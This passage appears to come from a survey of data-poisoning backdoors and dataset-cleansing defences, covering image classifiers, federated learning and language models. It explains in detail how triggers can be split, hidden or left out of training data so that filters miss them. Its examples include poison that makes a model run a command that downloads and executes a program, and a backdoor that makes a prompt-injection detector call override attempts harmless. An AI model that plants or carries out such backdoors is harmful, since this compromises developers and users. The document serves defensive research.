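The spectral method's results against split triggers with cover samples vary widely between experiments. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, report that it caught 83.6% of the poison from Adaptive-Blend and 85.9% from Adaptive-Patch when all classes were the same size, whereas Qi and colleagues had measured 13.3% and 10.0%. The amount of poison and other details of the set-up may also explain this difference.

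*RPP*'s method adds random noise to each image and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. Its premise is that a trigger holds the prediction steady, so the probabilities should change less for poisoned images than for clean ones. Lin and colleagues excluded backdoors with several triggers from their study.

*TED-LaST* (2025) reports that its detector reached F1 scores of 0.929 against Adaptive-Patch on CIFAR-10 and 0.980 on traffic signs. SCAn, an older filter that examines how the vectors in each class are distributed, detected nothing in the CIFAR-10 test. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) also reports good results against Adaptive-Blend. Its method is meant to separate the backdoor's features from the target class's normal features.

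A defence can use an independent model rather than rely on the suspect one alone. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) does this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The paper tests the defence on a wave-pattern trigger cut into 16 patches, with half of them hidden at random and the rest varied in strength. The defence caught most of the strongly marked images but missed many of the weakly marked ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a model learns from the weakly marked images that remain.

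A developer can also train only on samples that are almost certainly clean, though this means giving up most of the data. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that the spectral method and SPECTRE still perform poorly against the two adaptive attacks because the poison is scattered among the clean vectors, and it selects a clean subset instead. On STL-10, another set of small pictures, a subset of 500 images contained no poison from either attack, and one of 1,000 contained two poison images. A subset of 2,500 contained 43 from Adaptive-Blend and 37 from Adaptive-Patch.

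### Keys in different parts of a prompt

A language model's prompt often has separate parts, such as an instruction that describes the task and an input to work on. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put one piece of the trigger, which they call a key, in each part. They wanted the payload to appear only when both keys were in place. In one test, the task was to name the emotion in a message, the keys were two ordinary adverbs, and the payload was the answer "joy".

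Poison samples alone do not teach this condition. Both keys always occur together in them, so they fit the rules "the first key" and "the second key" just as well as "both keys". Cover samples, which have one key and the normal answer, rule out the single-key rules. The table shows the intended rule and how often LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered "joy". Poison samples made up 10% of the data. The single-key rates exclude messages whose correct answer was "joy".

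| Key in instruction | Key in input | Intended answer | "Joy" without cover samples | "Joy" with cover samples |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| no | no | normal | – | – |
| yes | no | normal | 1.86% | 1.42% |
| no | yes | normal | 99.96% | 1.66% |
| yes | yes | "joy" | 100.00% | 99.93% |

The model trained without cover samples learned to respond to the key in the input and ignore the other one. When cover samples were included in training, a single key produced "joy" no more often than in a clean model, which mistakenly gives that answer about 2% of the time.

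When Huang and colleagues used only cover samples with a single key, the model still answered "joy" to 44.25% of the test messages with both keys in the instruction and 22.62% of those with both in the input. It had learned to respond to the two keys together, but not that one had to be in the instruction and the other in the input. The version in the table therefore also used cover samples with both keys in the wrong places.

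An attacker who wants such a precise condition needs a lot of data. With *n* keys, each in its own part of the prompt, there are

2ⁿ − 2

incomplete combinations, not counting misplaced keys. That is two for two keys and 14 for four. Huang and colleagues used five kinds of cover sample for their two keys, each as numerous as the poison. When poison made up 3% of the 16,000 training messages, or 480 samples, the attack needed another 2,400 cover samples. It then succeeded every time on LLaMA-7B, and incomplete or misplaced keys produced "joy" at most 2.06% of the time. With half as many cover samples, another model, GPT-J, gave the payload for 35.11% of test messages with only the instruction key.

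At lower poisoning rates, the models had trouble learning the rule. With 1% poison, the attack on LLaMA-7B succeeded only 28.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more poison, but their measurements fluctuate. For LLaMA-30B, the success rate was 96.5% with 3% poison, 50.3% with 5% and 100% with 10%.

Cover samples can also hide the keys from a filter that counts how often each word appears with each answer, much as clean uses hide a common word used as a trigger. Each key appears in the poison samples and in four of the five kinds of cover sample, so only a fifth of its planted uses have the payload. Counting pairs of words raises this only to a quarter, because three kinds of cover sample contain both keys. If the filter also recorded which part of the prompt each word came from, it would find a perfect link between the two keys and "joy". But it is hard to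 know which combination to count, since ten thousand words form about 50 million pairs, even before the filter distinguishes their positions.

Dividing the keys helps less against a filter that checks the whole prompt. Huang and colleagues measured how much the keys raised the perplexity of the emotion prompts. One key raised the perplexity of the instruction alone by 505 and two keys raised it by 1,601, so a divided trigger would look less suspicious if each part were checked separately. For the whole prompt, the increase was 27 with the keys divided, 31 with both in the instruction and 22 with both in the input.

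Their study does not show whether such poison would survive dataset cleansing. They assumed that the attacker trains the model and hands it over, so they tested only defences that check a user's prompts. ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence harder to predict, removed none of the instruction keys and 12.1% of the input keys. The keys were common words, which ONION is poorly suited to find.

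### Input length as one of the keys

Part of the trigger may not be in the words. A language model needs each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so it also has information about the input's length. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that activates when the input reaches a certain length. Ninety poison samples, all ordinary texts of the right length with the attacker's label, were enough for an average attack success rate of 91.4% on a classification task.

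Wen and colleagues then combined length with a rare word. As with two keys, the rule has four cases, and only an input that contains the word and is long enough should produce the payload. They trained a model on 3,000 clean samples and 300 samples for each of the other three cases. The model relied mostly on the word and began to produce the payload for inputs that were too short. A word is either present or absent, but a model represents length on a smooth scale, so inputs just below and just above the limit have similar representations. The model learned the combined rule properly only after they added more cover samples with lengths close to the limit.

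In the original mixture, the rare word appears in 600 samples, half of which have normal answers. Searching for the word would still find all the poisoned samples, along with the 300 short cover samples. A filter that relies on the link between words and answers would get a weaker signal, unless it compared short and long samples separately.

Ordinary data can act as cover too, because some clean samples happen to have the triggering length. Increasing the number of such samples from 20 to 100 lowered the backdoor's success rate from 96.9% to 78.1% when it depended on one exact length, but only from 98.0% to 94.9% when any input above a limit activated it. A large and varied dataset may therefore weaken a narrow length condition without any filter.

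Deleting suspicious words does little against a trigger based on length alone. With ONION's strictest setting in these tests, the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time, and the small drop in success came from inputs that became too short to activate the backdoor. Wen and colleagues think the backdoor can be detected in principle. A developer who thinks of length as a possible trigger can give a trial model similar texts of different lengths and look for a sudden change in its answers. The researchers did not test any filter on the training data itself.

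### Pieces held by different contributors

In federated learning, several clients train one model without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the changed parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and starts the next round. The server never receives the training samples, so it cannot search them for strings or run them through a trial model.

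Xie and colleagues introduced the distributed backdoor attack for federated learning in 2020. They divided an image trigger among four malicious clients, each of which poisoned its own data with one piece, and then tested the finished model with the whole trigger. The attack appeared stronger, longer lasting and harder to detect than one in which a single client used the whole trigger.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, object that this comparison changes the number of attackers as well as the trigger. The divided-trigger attack uses four attackers and the whole-trigger attack uses one, so the divided-trigger attack usually delivers more poisoned updates. None of the 19 studies they reviewed compared a divided trigger with a whole trigger used by the same attackers.

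They made that comparison in 875 simulated training runs. In the main experiments, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random in each round. The trigger was four short bars. One version had a single attacker with the whole trigger, another had four attackers who each had the whole trigger, and a third had the same four attackers with one piece each. The runs used the same clients, data and order of selection.

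Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every repetition of all 30 combinations of data, model and timing. The average increase for each combination ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when they had the same opportunity to tune training with the whole and divided triggers.

Lian and colleagues also re-created the earlier experiment in which each attacker sends one strengthened update. After 100 further rounds with only honest clients, the divided attack retained 8.5 points more success than a single attacker who had sent one update, which agrees with the original claim. But four attackers with the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more than that single attacker. One attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the four attackers.

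Dividing the trigger can still help the attack if the pieces are far apart. On CIFAR-10, with the original compact layout, the divided trigger's success rate after 100 honest rounds was 9.6 points lower than the whole trigger's. It was 3.8 points higher with the bars eight pixels apart, and 16.6 points higher with one bar in each corner. The corner layout also helped with a second type of network, with greyscale versions of the images and with traffic signs.

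The reason is unclear, because moving the bars to the corners changes both how far apart they are and where they sit in the image. The benefit also depends on training. On two sets of simple grey images, small networks that trained only briefly on the poison learned the corner pieces badly, and the divided attack's success rate was about 63 points lower than the whole one's. Longer training had removed a similar disadvantage for the compact layout, but Lian and colleagues did not test longer training with the corner layout.

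Dividing the trigger did not make the updates harder to filter. On CIFAR-10, three defences that examine or compare updates reduced the success rate to between 9.4% and 27.7% for the whole trigger, and to between 3.0% and 8.8% for the divided one. They also accepted a smaller share of the updates carrying pieces of the trigger than of those carrying the whole trigger.

The corner layout did better against Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model and then trains the model to ignore it. After this repair, the divided backdoor still succeeded 58.4% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the whole one. The gap had been only 7.1 points before.

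If the contributors' samples end up in one dataset, the developer can inspect them together. Qi and colleagues tested a version of the distributed attack in which the pieces were separate pixels in different images of a single dataset. As with the partial pictures, dividing the trigger gave little protection without cover samples. SPECTRE removed 64% of the poison, and the attack success rate fell from 87.7% to 2.4%. The plain spectral method removed only a third of the poison but still reduced the success rate to 4.7%. With cover samples added, SPECTRE removed only 10% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded 62.5% of the time.

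### Which pieces the model responds to

Lian and colleagues tested whether a divided trigger is harmless until all its pieces are present. They tried every combination of the four bars on each model, and counted a model as requiring all the pieces if the whole trigger succeeded at least 80% of the time and every smaller combination at most 20%. None of the 180 models in the main test met this standard.

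In models trained on separate pieces of the trigger, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. The pieces had in effect become separate triggers, because each attacker paired one piece with the target class and nobody supplied cover samples to show that one piece was not enough. The language models that Huang and colleagues trained did learn to require both keys, but only with thousands of samples that taught them to.

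These partial triggers matter for testing a defence. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that used the distributed attack as a test case, and none checked whether individual pieces still worked after the defence was applied. In Lian and colleagues' own repair tests, no piece worked once the whole trigger had stopped working, but other defences might give a different result.

Even when the attacker does not divide a trigger, a model can respond to only a small part of it. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied LoRA, which fine-tunes a language model by training a small set of added parameters. The model's task was to recognise prompts that try to override an application's instructions. The trigger was a citation of an RFC and section number, where an RFC is one of the numbered documents that describe internet standards. The payload was the verdict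 that the prompt was harmless.

After training with 50 poison samples, Lelle put 42 different phrases in front of the test prompts. The table gives the average success rate for some of the groups.

| Phrase before the prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| Another RFC with a section number | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 90% |
| Another technical authority with a section number | 17% |
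| Another technical authority without a section number | 18% |
| A section number alone | 5% |

The word "RFC" accounted for nearly all of the trigger's effect. With only 20 poison samples, the exact trigger succeeded 53% of the time and other RFCs with section numbers 26%, so the model had first learned something closer to the full phrase. More poison samples made the backdoor stronger and less specific.

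Which piece matters is hard to predict. When Lelle used the same trigger on a different model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the important word was "per", which came before "RFC". Phrases that began with "per" succeeded 90% of the time on average, and others 5%. With a longer trigger made of common words, the first model responded to several of the words together, although some substitutions still worked. A model can therefore learn a combination without cover samples, but the attacker cannot rely on this happening.

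Lelle's detectors examine finished models, and the study did not filter any training data, but its results suggest a way to improve a string search. A developer who suspects a phrase can try its words separately on a trial model and then search the data for each word that triggers the backdoor. This could find variants that a search for the full phrase would miss. If the attacker has spread the pieces over different samples, the developer has to remove the samples for every piece, because any one piece may be enough to keep the backdoor working.

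## Poison that never shows the trigger or the payload

TrojanPuzzle leaves most of its payload in the poison files, and partial-trigger attacks leave part of the trigger in every poison sample, so a developer who guesses the right piece can still search for it. Other attacks leave out the whole trigger, and a few also leave out the payload. The model then has to learn the backdoor from samples that seem unrelated to it.

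### How other samples can take the place of the missing ones

Training affects a model only by changing its parameters, and two very different samples can change them in almost the same way. An attacker can therefore work out what change an openly poisoned sample would cause, then search for harmless-looking samples that cause the same change.

A very small text classifier shows how this works. Each word has a fixed vector of two numbers, and a text's vector *x* is the sum of its words' vectors. The model has two parameters, *w*, and gives the text a positive label with probability

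*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*x*))

A training step on a text labelled positive adds (1 − *p*)*x* to *w*. Suppose both parameters start at zero, and "teal" has the vector (1, 1), "lemon" (1, 0) and "boat" (0, 1). The attacker wants the model to label "teal" positive.

| Training text, labelled positive | Search for "teal" | Parameters after one step | Probability that "teal" is positive |
|---|---|---|---:|
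| none | no match | (0, 0) | 50% |
| "teal" | match | (0.5, 0.5) | 73% |
| "lemon boat" | no match | (0.5, 0.5) | 73% |

The text "lemon boat" has the same vector as "teal", so training on it has the same effect. But the attack works only if the attacker knows the vectors. In a model where "teal" has the vector (1, −1), the same training text would leave the probability for "teal" at 50%. The poison also raises the probability for "lemon" alone to 62%, and clean texts that use "lemon" or "boat" with a negative label would push it back down.

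A real network has millions or billions of parameters, and an exact match is unlikely. Researchers measure how well two changes agree by their cosine similarity:

cos(*g*, *h*) = *g*·*h* / (|*g*| |*h*|)

Here *g* is the change the attacker's sample causes, and *h* is the change the missing sample would cause. The value is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The attacker usually can't see the developer's model, so they calculate both changes on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and adjust the poison samples to bring the value closer to 1.

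### Hidden-trigger images

An early attack on image classifiers matched internal vectors instead of parameter changes. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) assumes that a developer downloads a well-known pretrained network and retrains only its last layer to tell two classes of object apart. The attacker wants the retrained network to classify pictures of the first class as the second whenever they contain a small coloured patch.

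Each poison image is a picture of the second class with its correct label. The attacker changes each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. These changes are hard to see, but they move the image's internal vector close to that of a picture of the first class with the patch. When the last layer learns to assign such vectors to the second class, it also assigns pictures with the patch to that class. The trigger never appears in the training data, and the payload, which is the label of the second class, appears only on pictures where it is correct.

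Saha and colleagues tested ten random pairs of classes, adding 100 poison images to 800 clean ones in the second class. The retrained models correctly classified 98.2% of ordinary test pictures, but only 43.7% of pictures from the first class with the patch added. Poison with a visible patch and a wrong label lowered that figure to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly weaker.

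They then applied the spectral method to the class they knew was poisoned, removing 135 of its 900 images. In eight of the ten pairs it removed none of the 100 poison images, and in the other two it removed 55 and 8. Removing images at random would have caught about 15, so the method did worse than chance in nine pairs. This suggests that the poison images were closer to the middle of the class than many clean ones.

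The way the developer trains the model may explain this result. The spectral method requires the model to amplify the trigger's effect on the vectors. Here the developer trained only the last layer on the poison, so the frozen earlier layers could not amplify that effect.

The attack depends on the same arrangement, because the attacker has to know which pretrained network the developer will use. When Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) trained whole networks from scratch on such poison in *Sleeper Agent*, the attack succeeded only 4.1% of the time on average. A network that starts from random parameters develops different vectors, so the match is lost.

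Souri and colleagues therefore matched parameter changes. They altered 500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, by no more than Saha and colleagues had allowed. The attack succeeded 85.3% of the time when the attacker knew the network's architecture but not its parameters. Poison prepared on one architecture succeeded only 29% to 32% of the time on two others. Preparing it on several architectures raised the rate to between 42% and 63% on an architecture not among them.

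The filters did better against this attack. The spectral method reduced the success rate to 37.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92.2% to 89.9%. Activation clustering reduced the success rate to 15.2%, but accuracy dropped to 72.4%, probably because the filter removed so many clean images. The poisoned images again did not contain the trigger, but its effects can still appear in the vectors. The poison may have been easier to find this time because the whole network had trained on it.

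### Sentences that never name the film

Text is harder to disguise this way because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only swap one word for another. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) started with sentences that contained the trigger and replaced words one at a time until none of the trigger's tokens remained. They chose each replacement by estimating how training on the new sentence would affect the model's response to the trigger.

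In the main experiment, the trigger was the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die" and the payload was a positive verdict. The team added 50 poison samples to 67,439 training examples for a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The samples had positive labels but never mentioned the film. The trained model judged 49 of 100 negative sentences about the film to be positive. When the poison samples contained the title, it judged all 100 to be positive. Accuracy on other texts fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

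A film title, unlike a coloured patch, appears without the attacker's help, so anyone who criticises the film can trigger the backdoor. The attacker needs some knowledge of the training data and the model's architecture, but not the model's parameters. Wallace and colleagues always tested the poison on newly trained models, but they did not test other architectures.

The attack was weaker on other tasks. With 150 poison samples in its training data, a language model wrote negative texts about the "Apple iPhone" nearly 20% of the time. Those samples left out the name but kept complaints about phones with other names, so the model may partly have generalised from one phone to another. To make a translation model turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee", Wallace and colleagues had to leave the word "coffee" in the poison, and the mistranslation then appeared in just over 40% of the tests.

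They proposed three defences for the sentiment model. Two of them involve the developer searching through 6,970 samples, and the figures for those two are averages over three trigger phrases.

| Defence | What the developer has to know | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training early | nothing about the attack | a weaker backdoor | lower accuracy |
| Inspect the samples with the highest perplexity first | nothing about the trigger | 18 of 50 poison samples found | 622 samples to inspect |
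| Inspect the samples closest to misclassified texts with the trigger | the trigger and some texts it affects | 42 of 50 poison samples found | 1,555 samples to inspect |

Early stopping works because the model learns the main task faster than the backdoor. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the backdoor, so they can't tell when to stop. Wallace and colleagues describe this effect for poison that names the film, so it is less certain how much early stopping helps against poison that doesn't.

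Perplexity helps because the word replacements often leave broken English. This method found 18 poison samples among 622, while a random selection of the same size would contain only four or five. But genuine reviews also contain unusual sentences, and the developer still has to read about 35 samples for each poison sample found.

The third defence uses the distance between the model's internal vectors. It finds most of the poison, but only after someone has noticed the backdoor and identified the trigger. Before the model trained on the poison, many poison samples were farther from texts about the film than ordinary training samples were. So the poison does not have to resemble the trigger inside the model, unlike the poison in the attack by Saha and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues report how many samples each search finds, but not how often the attack succeeds after the developer removes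 them and retrains.

### Secrets that the pretraining data do not contain

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, kept both the complete trigger and its link to the payload out of a language model's pretraining data. They wanted dataset owners to be able to find out whether someone had trained a model on their data. The trigger is a secret prompt of 256 random tokens, and the payload is a secret response of one to ten random tokens. The owner adds texts that affect the model's parameters similarly to the secret prompt followed by its response. These texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

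To check a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and sees whether each token of the response is among the model's ℓ most probable next tokens. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the model has never seen the dataset, the probability that all *n* response tokens pass this test by chance is

(ℓ / *V*)ⁿ

The vocabulary in the experiments had 49,136 tokens. With ℓ = 20, one token passes by chance about 0.04% of the time, and four tokens all pass with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A 360-million-parameter model produced a result about that unlikely on four secrets with one-token responses. With five-token responses, a 1.4-billion-parameter model produced a result that would occur by chance with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵.

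Such tiny probabilities are strong evidence that the poison changed the model, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed. A token passes the test even if the model ranks it twentieth and would rarely output it. Passing is enough to trace a dataset, but an attacker would usually want the model to output the payload.

Bouaziz and colleagues also tried splitting the secret prompt and response across samples, each containing one token from the prompt and one from the response among random tokens. The best result had a probability of about 10⁻⁴, far weaker evidence than the indirect poison gave. The split samples therefore taught the model less than samples chosen for their effect on the parameters.

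The dataset owner has to know the model's architecture and tokenizer and train a similar model to prepare the poison. The two models can differ in size. Poison prepared on the 1.4-billion-parameter model worked better on a 135-million-parameter model than poison prepared on a model of the same size. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test a different tokenizer.

The poison texts are mostly strings of unrelated words, and a classifier that rates the quality of web text marked all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that this classifier or a perplexity filter could remove them. They don't report how many clean texts either filter would discard, but many developers already filter web text for quality. A search for the whole secret would find nothing, though pieces of it can remain. In the published example, the words "fulfil" and "Walter" appear in both the secret and the poison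 text.

### A rule that the poison states but does not demonstrate

An attacker who writes ordinary sentences does not need a surrogate model. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of written poison for their command-line models, demonstrations and declarations. A demonstration is a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. A declaration is a document, such as a manual page or a change log, that presents the link between trigger and payload as a fact.

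Suppose a backdoor makes a model switch to German when a text mentions "teal". A demonstration might be an English text that mentions "teal" and continues in German. A declaration might be the sentence "The harbour office answers in German when a letter mentions teal." A filter that looks for changes of language would miss the declaration because it contains no German.

The payload was a fixed command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's web address. A model cannot guess that address, so the declarations had to include it. They also contained the trigger, and lacked only an example of an assistant carrying out the behaviour.

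The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters after clean post-training. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and an attack counted as successful if the payload appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Trigger | Demonstrations | Declarations |
|---|---:|---:|
| A rare string of characters | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| A file path that contains a company's name | 3.2% | 92.7% |

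With declarations and the file-path trigger, the model produced the payload in 50.9% of single attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily replaces a habit of responding in a certain way but does not correct a false belief about what a situation calls for. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it separately.

This attacker does not need to know the architecture, the tokenizer or the format of the conversations used in post-training. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would struggle to catch poison made of ordinary prose and file paths, but they did not run a filter on the data. The command they used is fixed, so it is still a literal signature. By their figures, a poisoning rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents, so a developer who counted web addresses inside commands might notice one that appeared unusually often. That would be harder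 with only 2,500 poisoned documents, though the backdoor was also much weaker at that level.

The exact trigger is harder to find. The main tests used file paths that did not appear in the poison, and they worked as well as the paths that did. If a developer discovered the backdoor through one of these new paths, a search for the complete path would find no poison. A search for the company's name would find it, along with any clean documents that mention the company.

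### Triggers that differ from the one in training

Image classifiers can respond to new triggers in a similar way. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which every poison image carries the same faint pattern and a wrong label. The attacker later uses other patterns against the finished model, so the training data contains the payload and one trigger but not the triggers used later.

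Feng and colleagues explain this in terms of the network's internal vectors. Training gathers images with the original pattern in a region that the network assigns to the target class. A new pattern works if it moves images into the same region, even if it looks different. They prove that this is sure to happen for nearly all images with the new pattern if

*a* + *r* < γ / (2*L*)

where *a* is the distance between the average vectors for the two patterns, and *r* is the radius around the new average that contains nearly all images with the new pattern. The lead of the target class over its closest rival at the original average is γ, and *L* is the most that any class's score can change per unit of distance. The factor of 2 allows for the target's score to fall while a rival's score rises.

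On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the original pattern succeeded 99.5% of the time and the new patterns 97.1% on average. Random patterns from the same restricted set succeeded 75.0% of the time, or 93.5% if they also passed a check on the surrogate model's vectors. Patterns from outside the set succeeded 10.1% of the time, about what chance would give with ten classes.

The attacker needs separate training data and a surrogate model, but not the developer's data or architecture. Evidence on cleansing is limited. Feng and colleagues plot the spectral method's statistic and find little separation between clean and poison images, but they do not report how much poison the filter would remove or how well the attack would work after retraining. Every poison image still contains the same pattern, so other filters might find it. But the attack does defeat a developer who captures a trigger in use and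 searches the training images for that trigger.

### Preferences without their subject

Draganov and colleagues told a language model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday requests briefly. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject, leaving what looked like ordinary short answers about temperature conversion or grammar. Their judge and word-frequency filter mostly missed this poison, but models trained on it still named the subject as their favourite far more often than models trained on clean data did.

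The attacker does not have to calculate parameter changes or know which model the developer will train. Answers from Google's Gemma-3 also influenced OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between subjects and subtle wording choices, but they have not identified the features that carry the preference.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the subject when asked for its favourite, after training on data that had gone through each defence. The first row is a comparison in which the researchers removed 10% of the samples at random. Models trained on clean data scored close to zero.

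| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random removal | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral method | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Language-model judge with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

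The clustering method, the spectral method and SPECTRE had little chance in this test, because they need a clean majority to compare the poison with, and every sample in these datasets was poison. The vectors also came from a general-purpose text encoder that had never been trained on the poison. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these filters would handle a few such samples in a large clean dataset. The judge's failure is more informative, because the judge did not need clean samples for comparison and was told exactly what the attacker wanted.

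Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor with both the trigger and the payload hidden. A model told to love Reagan rewrote the questions, and a model told to love Catholicism answered them. The researchers removed visible references to both subjects, then mixed 25,000 of these samples with 25,000 clean ones. Models trained on this mix mentioned Catholicism more often when a question named Reagan. Mentioning the United States also had this effect, though a smaller one, so the trigger was not exact. The backdoor survived both the fully informed judge and the rewriting of every answer. It worked much less well when the researchers swapped the two subjects.

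The main limitation is how much poison the attack needs. In a separate test of the simple preference, 2,000 poison samples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. The share of poison mattered more than the number of poison samples, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors with a visible trigger. Clean data can therefore dilute this kind of poison, so it suits an attacker who supplies much of a fine-tuning dataset better than one who slips a few hundred documents into a web crawl.

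## The limits of judging samples singly, and defences that look elsewhere

The judge that Draganov and colleagues tested failed because no single poisoned answer contained anything suspicious. A better judge might detect subtler clues, but inspecting samples one at a time cannot reveal patterns that exist only across samples.

### Two bits with a fixed sum

Suppose every text in a dataset carries one bit, such as whether its word count is even, and that in clean data this bit is as random as a coin flip. An attacker adds texts in pairs, choosing the first text's bit by flipping a coin and giving the second text the opposite bit.

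| First bit | Second bit | Share of clean pairs | Share of the attacker's pairs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0% |

Each of the attacker's bits has a 50% chance of being 1, just like a clean bit. If the texts are otherwise ordinary, a filter that judges each one alone will flag the attacker's texts exactly as often as clean ones, so its recall equals its false-positive rate, whatever rule it uses. A filter that adds up the bits in each pair can detect the attack, because the probability that 50 pairs would all add up to 1 by chance is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶.

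But the developer has to know which texts belong together. Unless something else identifies the partners, the only clue is that the 100 bits contain exactly 50 ones. That also happens in about 8% of runs of 100 fair coin flips, and any 50 ones and 50 zeros can form pairs that add up to 1. Looking for partners also takes a lot of computation, since a dataset of 155 million documents contains about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ pairs.

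The argument applies to filters and doesn't show that a model would learn anything from such pairs. Training has a similar limitation. If it computes a separate update for each text and adds the updates together, the attacker's pairs have the same average effect as independent bits. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so the link within each pair could leave some trace, but a model may well not learn it through ordinary training.

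A model is more likely to learn the rule if both bits are in the same sample. If a label is positive whenever the two bits differ, neither bit alone predicts the label, so a word count like that of He and colleagues finds nothing. A network can still learn the rule, though it may need many examples, as the language models with two keys did. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an argument by Kaneko that poisoning can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn, because a poisoning method that plants a backdoor is also a method for learning the trigger's rule from samples. The attacker therefore has to leave a pattern that training can find, even if a particular filter misses it.

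### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

A filter that compares samples still has to distinguish malicious patterns from harmless ones. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the data alone is not enough to do this. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to classify it as a cat. The pictures were plausible and correctly labelled, so there would have to be some further reason to remove them.

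An attacker may not need to change the training data, because some features that nobody planted work like triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes "deer" more likely.

Every defence must therefore assume something about the data or the attack, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption. For example, some defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poison samples do not help the model classify clean ones.

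Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To measure a feature's strength, they train models on random parts of the data and test them on samples with that feature that were not in the training set. Let *g*(*k*) be how strongly the models favour the given labels, on average, when exactly *k* training samples have the feature. The strength is the effect of adding one more:

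*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because adding a few photographs of it to the training set quickly improves a model's recognition of that breed. Grass is a weak one because another photograph containing it changes little. The defence assumes that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with the same number of samples, when strength is measured with a fixed fraction of each feature's samples in the training set. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one.

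To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they trained 100,000 models for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. From the results they estimated how much each training image affects the model's answer on every other image. They then searched for a group of images that strongly support one another. An exact search would take too long, so they ran an approximate one from 1,000 random starting points for each group size. Images that often ended up in the chosen groups scored high, and the filter usually removed the top-scoring 10%.

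In eight tests with 1.5% to 10% poison, the undefended models correctly classified 10.7% to 75.6% of images with the trigger. After filtering and retraining with the new method, they correctly classified 83.1% to 85.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that training on poisoned samples does not improve performance on clean ones, did slightly better in six of the tests. In one of the other two, it left accuracy on triggered images at 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the new method.

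The assumption initially failed in one test with 5% poison. Random halves of the dataset contained so many poison images that the model had already fully learned the backdoor, so one more image made no difference and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem, but Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed it by looking at images they knew to be poisoned. A developer would not know which images were poisoned and would have to try several subset sizes. The eight tests also did not include split triggers, whose pieces might count as several weaker features.

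### How the loss changes during training

Few developers can train 100,000 models, but a single training run also shows how the model learns each sample. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses this information in a filter called Telltale, which records each sample's loss after every pass through the data and so builds a loss curve. The model learns different tasks from clean and poison samples, so their curves may fluctuate differently even when their average losses overlap.

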